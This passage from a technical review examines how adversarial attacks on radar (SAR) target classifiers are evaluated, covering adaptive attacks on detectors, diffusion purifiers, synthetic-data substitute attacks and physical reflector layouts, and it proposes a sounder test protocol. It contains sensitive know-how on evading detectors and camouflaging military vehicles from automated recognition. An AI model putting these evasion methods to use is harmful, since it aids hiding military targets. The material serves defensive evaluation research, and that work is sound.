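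The test's result depends on the exact form of the attack's loss. If one part of the loss is thousands of times larger than the other, the search optimises that part and makes little progress on the other. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

The same approach would work against Ye and colleagues' uncertainty-based detector. The attacker would subtract a multiple of the mutual information from OTSA's loss and average over draws of the network's weights, but would have to try several multiples.

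### How image research came to demand this

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who did not know the detector existed, knew its type but not its parameters, or knew everything about it. A stronger attack was enough to make six of the ten much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Against attacks designed to evade them, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

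One detector caught 98.5% of the attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker targeted it directly, every attack succeeded, and the average size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On small colour photographs, even when the attacker ignored it, that type of detector needed a false-alarm rate of 40% to catch 70% of the attacks.

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. With BPDA and averaging, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

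By 2020, designers usually tested their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the designers had tried to test them this way. A designer's own attack can be too weak, so readers need to know how strong the attack was before giving much weight to a claim that a paper "tested adaptive attacks".

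### The dispute over diffusion purifiers

Diffusion purifiers are the image defences most closely related to semantic smoothing, and researchers still disagree about how strong they are. Published robust accuracies for DiffPure vary, even on the same collection of small photographs. The table uses figures from Kassis and colleagues, who last revised their study in February 2026. Clean accuracy was around 90%.

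| Test of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Earlier attack, one cleaned copy | 62.1% |
| Corrected gradients, one cleaned copy | 48.1% |
| Corrected gradients, majority of ten copies | 39.5% |
| Corrected gradients, every one of ten copies must be right | 17.2% |
| Low-frequency attack, majority of 128 copies | 3.1% |

The first drop comes from errors in the software that earlier researchers used to compute gradients. The 17.2% figure applies to an attacker who can resubmit an input until one random run fails, as a spammer can. The majority-vote figure is fairer for radar. A radar may make several passes over a parked tank with reflectors round it, and the attacker then needs the classifier to fail on every pass, because a single correct label can reveal the tank.

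The low-frequency attack spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels and limits a measure of visible difference instead of the change per pixel, so its 3.1% is not directly comparable with results under a per-pixel limit. The attack is still relevant to SAR because DiffPure's noise masks fine detail more easily than broad shapes, and a scatterer in a SAR chip is a broad shape.

Kassis and colleagues also tested MimicDiffusion, which builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 92.7%, but the software they used left out the gradient that runs through the guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included that gradient, accuracy fell to 25.8% by majority vote over 128 copies. A defence therefore can't be assumed safe because it starts from noise. The result doesn't show that semantic smoothing would fail, because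 there the chip guides the views through a different mechanism.

In response, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) proposed *TARO*, which adjusts the image step by step to make it more probable under a diffusion model, using several noise levels at once. Under the low-frequency attack, a version of TARO that also models the attacker's changes kept 90.1% accuracy, while DiffPure fell to 0%. They ran this test on 64 images and averaged each gradient over 20 runs, compared with 128 runs in *DiffBreak*.

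Plain TARO scored 88.3% against PGD with an approximate gradient, but 71.1% when Wesego and Rooshenas used a stronger group of attacks and followed the whole cleaning process. The version with the attack model stayed at 87.5%. These are good results, but they come from the defence's own designers, and given the history of the field, it seems wise to wait for somebody else to attack it.

The computation required slows this kind of testing. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports about 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time for a limited attack on one diffusion purifier, with 100 images. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) leaves one competing defence out of its adaptive test because each evaluation needs three diffusion passes. For semantic smoothing, an attack of 100 steps that averages over 20 views, each with an assumed 50 denoising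 steps, would run the denoiser 100,000 times per chip, plus the backward passes for the gradients. A defence can therefore look robust partly because few people have the computing power to attack it, although a state that wants to hide its tanks does.

### What the radar tests included

The table applies these standards to the main radar defences. "Inside the search" means the attacker optimised the changes with the defence in place.

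| Defence | Attack tested | What the attacker knew | Defence inside the search? | Data | Form of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on false scatterers (Peng and colleagues) | SMGAA, PGD | Network | Probably | MSTAR | Simulated scatterers, pixel changes |
| Smoothing, median filter, resizing (Peng and colleagues) | SMGAA, PGD and others | Network, not the filter | No | MSTAR | Simulated scatterers, pixel changes |
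| Spectral filter (Guesmi and Alouani) | Looped noise | Network and filter | Yes | Echoes of road users | Noise added to recordings |
| Cascade (Shen and colleagues) | FGSM, PGD, transfer | Network or a substitute | No attack on the full cascade | Range profiles of air targets | Changes to the profile |
| Cadence-velocity diagram (Czerkawski and colleagues) | PGD | Network | Attack came after the transform | Human activities | Changes to the diagram |
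| JPEG compression, randomised smoothing (Zhang, Qin and colleagues) | SRAW, PGD and others | Network | Not stated | SAR chips | Warping, pixel changes |
| Uncertainty alarm (Ye and colleagues) | OTSA | Network, not the alarm | No | MSTAR | Simulated scatterers |
| Energy alarm | FGSM, repeated FGSM | Network and alarm | Yes, with one penalty weight | MSTAR | Pixel changes |
| Semantic smoothing (Brignac and colleagues) | FGSM, PGD, SMGAA, OTSA | Network, not the generator | No | MSTAR | Simulated scatterers, pixel changes |

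Only the spectral filter and the energy alarm were tested against attacks redesigned to beat them. The filter's test is convincing because the attack succeeded. The attack on the energy alarm failed, but it used one untuned weight, so its failure is weak evidence that the alarm can resist such attacks, for the reasons Carlini and Wagner give.

Training on false scatterers has also been tested adaptively if Peng and colleagues recomputed their attacks on the trained network, which seems likely from their numbers. The cadence-velocity test is a borderline case because PGD altered the finished diagram, which an attacker outside the system can't access.

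The results for Peng and colleagues' filters, the uncertainty alarm and semantic smoothing don't count as adaptive.

### Attackers who have only simulated data

Adaptive tests underestimate a defence if they assume the attacker knows more than any real attacker could. An enemy is unlikely to have a military classifier's weights or training images, but does know its own vehicles and can simulate how they look to radar. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* measures how effective attacks based on such simulations are.

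The study uses SAMPLE, a public dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory with 1,345 pairs of measured and synthetic images of ten vehicles. Both images in a pair show the same vehicle from the same direction. The attacker trains a substitute network on the synthetic images, computes a perturbation for each one and adds it to the paired measured image. The study tests the attack on eleven networks trained on measured images. No pixel may change by more than 16/255. Random noise of that size caused errors in fewer than 0.2% of cases.

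The team also developed a way to tune the substitute without any measured data. It makes a noisy copy of each synthetic image to stand in for the unknown measured one, then retrains the network so that the gradients on the two images point in nearly the same direction:

$$\min_w\ \mathcal{L}(f_w(x_{syn}),y) - \lambda\cos\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_{syn}),\ \nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_{syn}+n)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the noise and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term. An automatic search then adjusts two settings of the network's architecture, again to align gradients. The next table gives average fooling rates with ResNet-18 as the substitute.

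| Attack | Measured data | Synthetic data | Synthetic data, tuned substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.9% | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| TI (translation-invariant attack) | 78.7% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| CDA (a trained generator of perturbations) | 79.5% | 39.5% | 49.3% |

Without access to measured data, the attacker's success rate falls by about half. Tuning recovers most of that loss for PGD and about a quarter to two fifths of it for the stronger attacks.

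The substitute's accuracy on measured images was a poor predictor of how well its attacks worked on the victims. Before tuning, it recognised 66.5% of the measured images. Training it with random noise raised this to 90.9%, but its PGD examples then fooled the victims only 17.6% of the time. The fully tuned substitute recognised just 46.8% of the images, and its examples fooled the victims 45.2% of the time, averaged over five runs. A defender therefore can't judge the danger from how accurately a network trained on simulations classifies real radar images.

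The rates are lower for false scatterers. The team computed three SMGAA scatterers per image for 100 synthetic images and tested them on four victims. The scatterers fooled the victims 26.3% of the time, or 35.3% with the tuned substitute. In the original SMGAA tests, scatterers computed on measured MSTAR images fooled other networks at almost the same rate, 25.7%. The datasets and networks differ, but the similar rates suggest that a scatterer attack loses most of its effectiveness when the attacker lacks the victim's network, and little more when the attacker also lacks its data.

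The set-up still favours the attacker in some ways. None of the victim classifiers had a defence, and the attacker had a synthetic image from the exact viewing angle of every test image. All the angles lay within one 70° sector. The victims had trained on the same measured images that the team then attacked, which a defender in the field could not arrange. The attack weakened when the team trained substitutes and victims on different random subsets.

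An attacker who knows the type of defence but not its parameters falls between this attacker and one who knows everything. In Carlini and Wagner's test, he trains his own copy of the classifier and detector on similar data and attacks the copy. This is realistic for radar, since the methods are in the open literature and MSTAR is public. The table above includes no such test. Reporting its result beside the full-knowledge result would be useful, because the gap between the two would measure how much of the protection depends on keeping the parameters secret.

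### Do physical limits protect the defender?

An attacker who has to build his perturbation can adjust only a few numbers. Three scatterers give him 21, and four of Lemeire and colleagues' reflectors give him 13. Each extra demand, such as avoiding detection or fooling a vote over several views, leaves him less freedom. A pixel attack can meet many demands at once because it has thousands of numbers to adjust. The physical attacker must also commit to a design before the radar passes, without seeing the image or the classifier's output, and placement errors will first spoil the solutions that only just meet all their demands. A defence that fails against adaptive PGD might therefore still hold against adaptive reflectors.

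Changing just 21 numbers was still enough to fool undefended networks 87.2% of the time, so an attack could lose some of that success and remain useful. The small search space also lets the attacker work by trial and error, as the genetic search in SAIPAS does. Masked gradients offer no protection against this kind of search because it doesn't use gradients. Running the search against semantic smoothing would take a lot of computation but would be possible. With 170,000 chips for one vehicle, ten views of each chip and 50 denoising steps per view, the denoiser would run 85 million times. At an assumed 1,000 runs a second, that takes about a day.

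Attackers are also less constrained than they appear. A cap on pixel changes has no counterpart in the field, where an attacker can add another reflector or use a larger one. The physics that restricts attackers also gives their false echoes the same shape as real ones, so filters remove them poorly. SAIPAS layouts transferred well to other networks, so an attacker may not need access to the victim's network.

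I find the second argument stronger for defences that clean the image. The first is more plausible for alarms, because the attacker has to fool the classifier without setting off the alarm, and those goals may conflict. Nobody has tested either argument. A direct comparison would include the same defence in the PGD and OTSA searches and measure which attack's success rate falls more. Until someone does this, physical limits justify testing with physical attacks, but not leaving the defence out of the search.

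### A minimal sound test

A test that met the objections in the earlier sections would need little beyond existing software:

1. **Add the false echo before normalisation.** The tester adds the simulated reflector to the complex image, then runs detection, cropping and scaling on the sum. Otherwise the test misses the dimming that a bright reflector causes.
2. **Put the full pipeline in the search.** The attacker optimises against scaling, defence, classifier and alarm together. He averages over any randomness and uses a smooth substitute only where he can't compute the real gradient. A second search without gradients checks the first. If it does better, the gradients were misleading. Success should also approach 100% as the tester relaxes the limits on the attacker, and if it doesn't, the search is probably stuck.
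3. **Vary the aspect angle.** One fixed arrangement has to work over many azimuths and at more than one depression angle, and the tester scores it at angles the search never used.
4. **Report what the defence costs.** Clean accuracy and the false-alarm rate belong beside every robust accuracy, on the same chips. A random defence also makes different errors on clean chips from run to run, as *Keep It Real* notes, so the tester has to repeat the clean runs too.

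If the system has an alarm, an attack succeeds when the label is wrong and the alarm stays silent. If 600 of 1,000 attacked chips get a wrong label and the alarm catches 400 of those, the attack succeeds on the remaining 200, or 20% of the time. Any of the 400 correctly labelled chips that set off the alarm still need an analyst, so not all of the correct labels help the defender.

The number of chips limits how precisely such a test can measure robust accuracy. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about ±4 percentage points with 500 chips and about ±12 with 64. If computing time is short, it is better to attack fewer chips thoroughly than many chips with a weak search, because adding chips reduces the random error but not the error from an attack that stopped too early.
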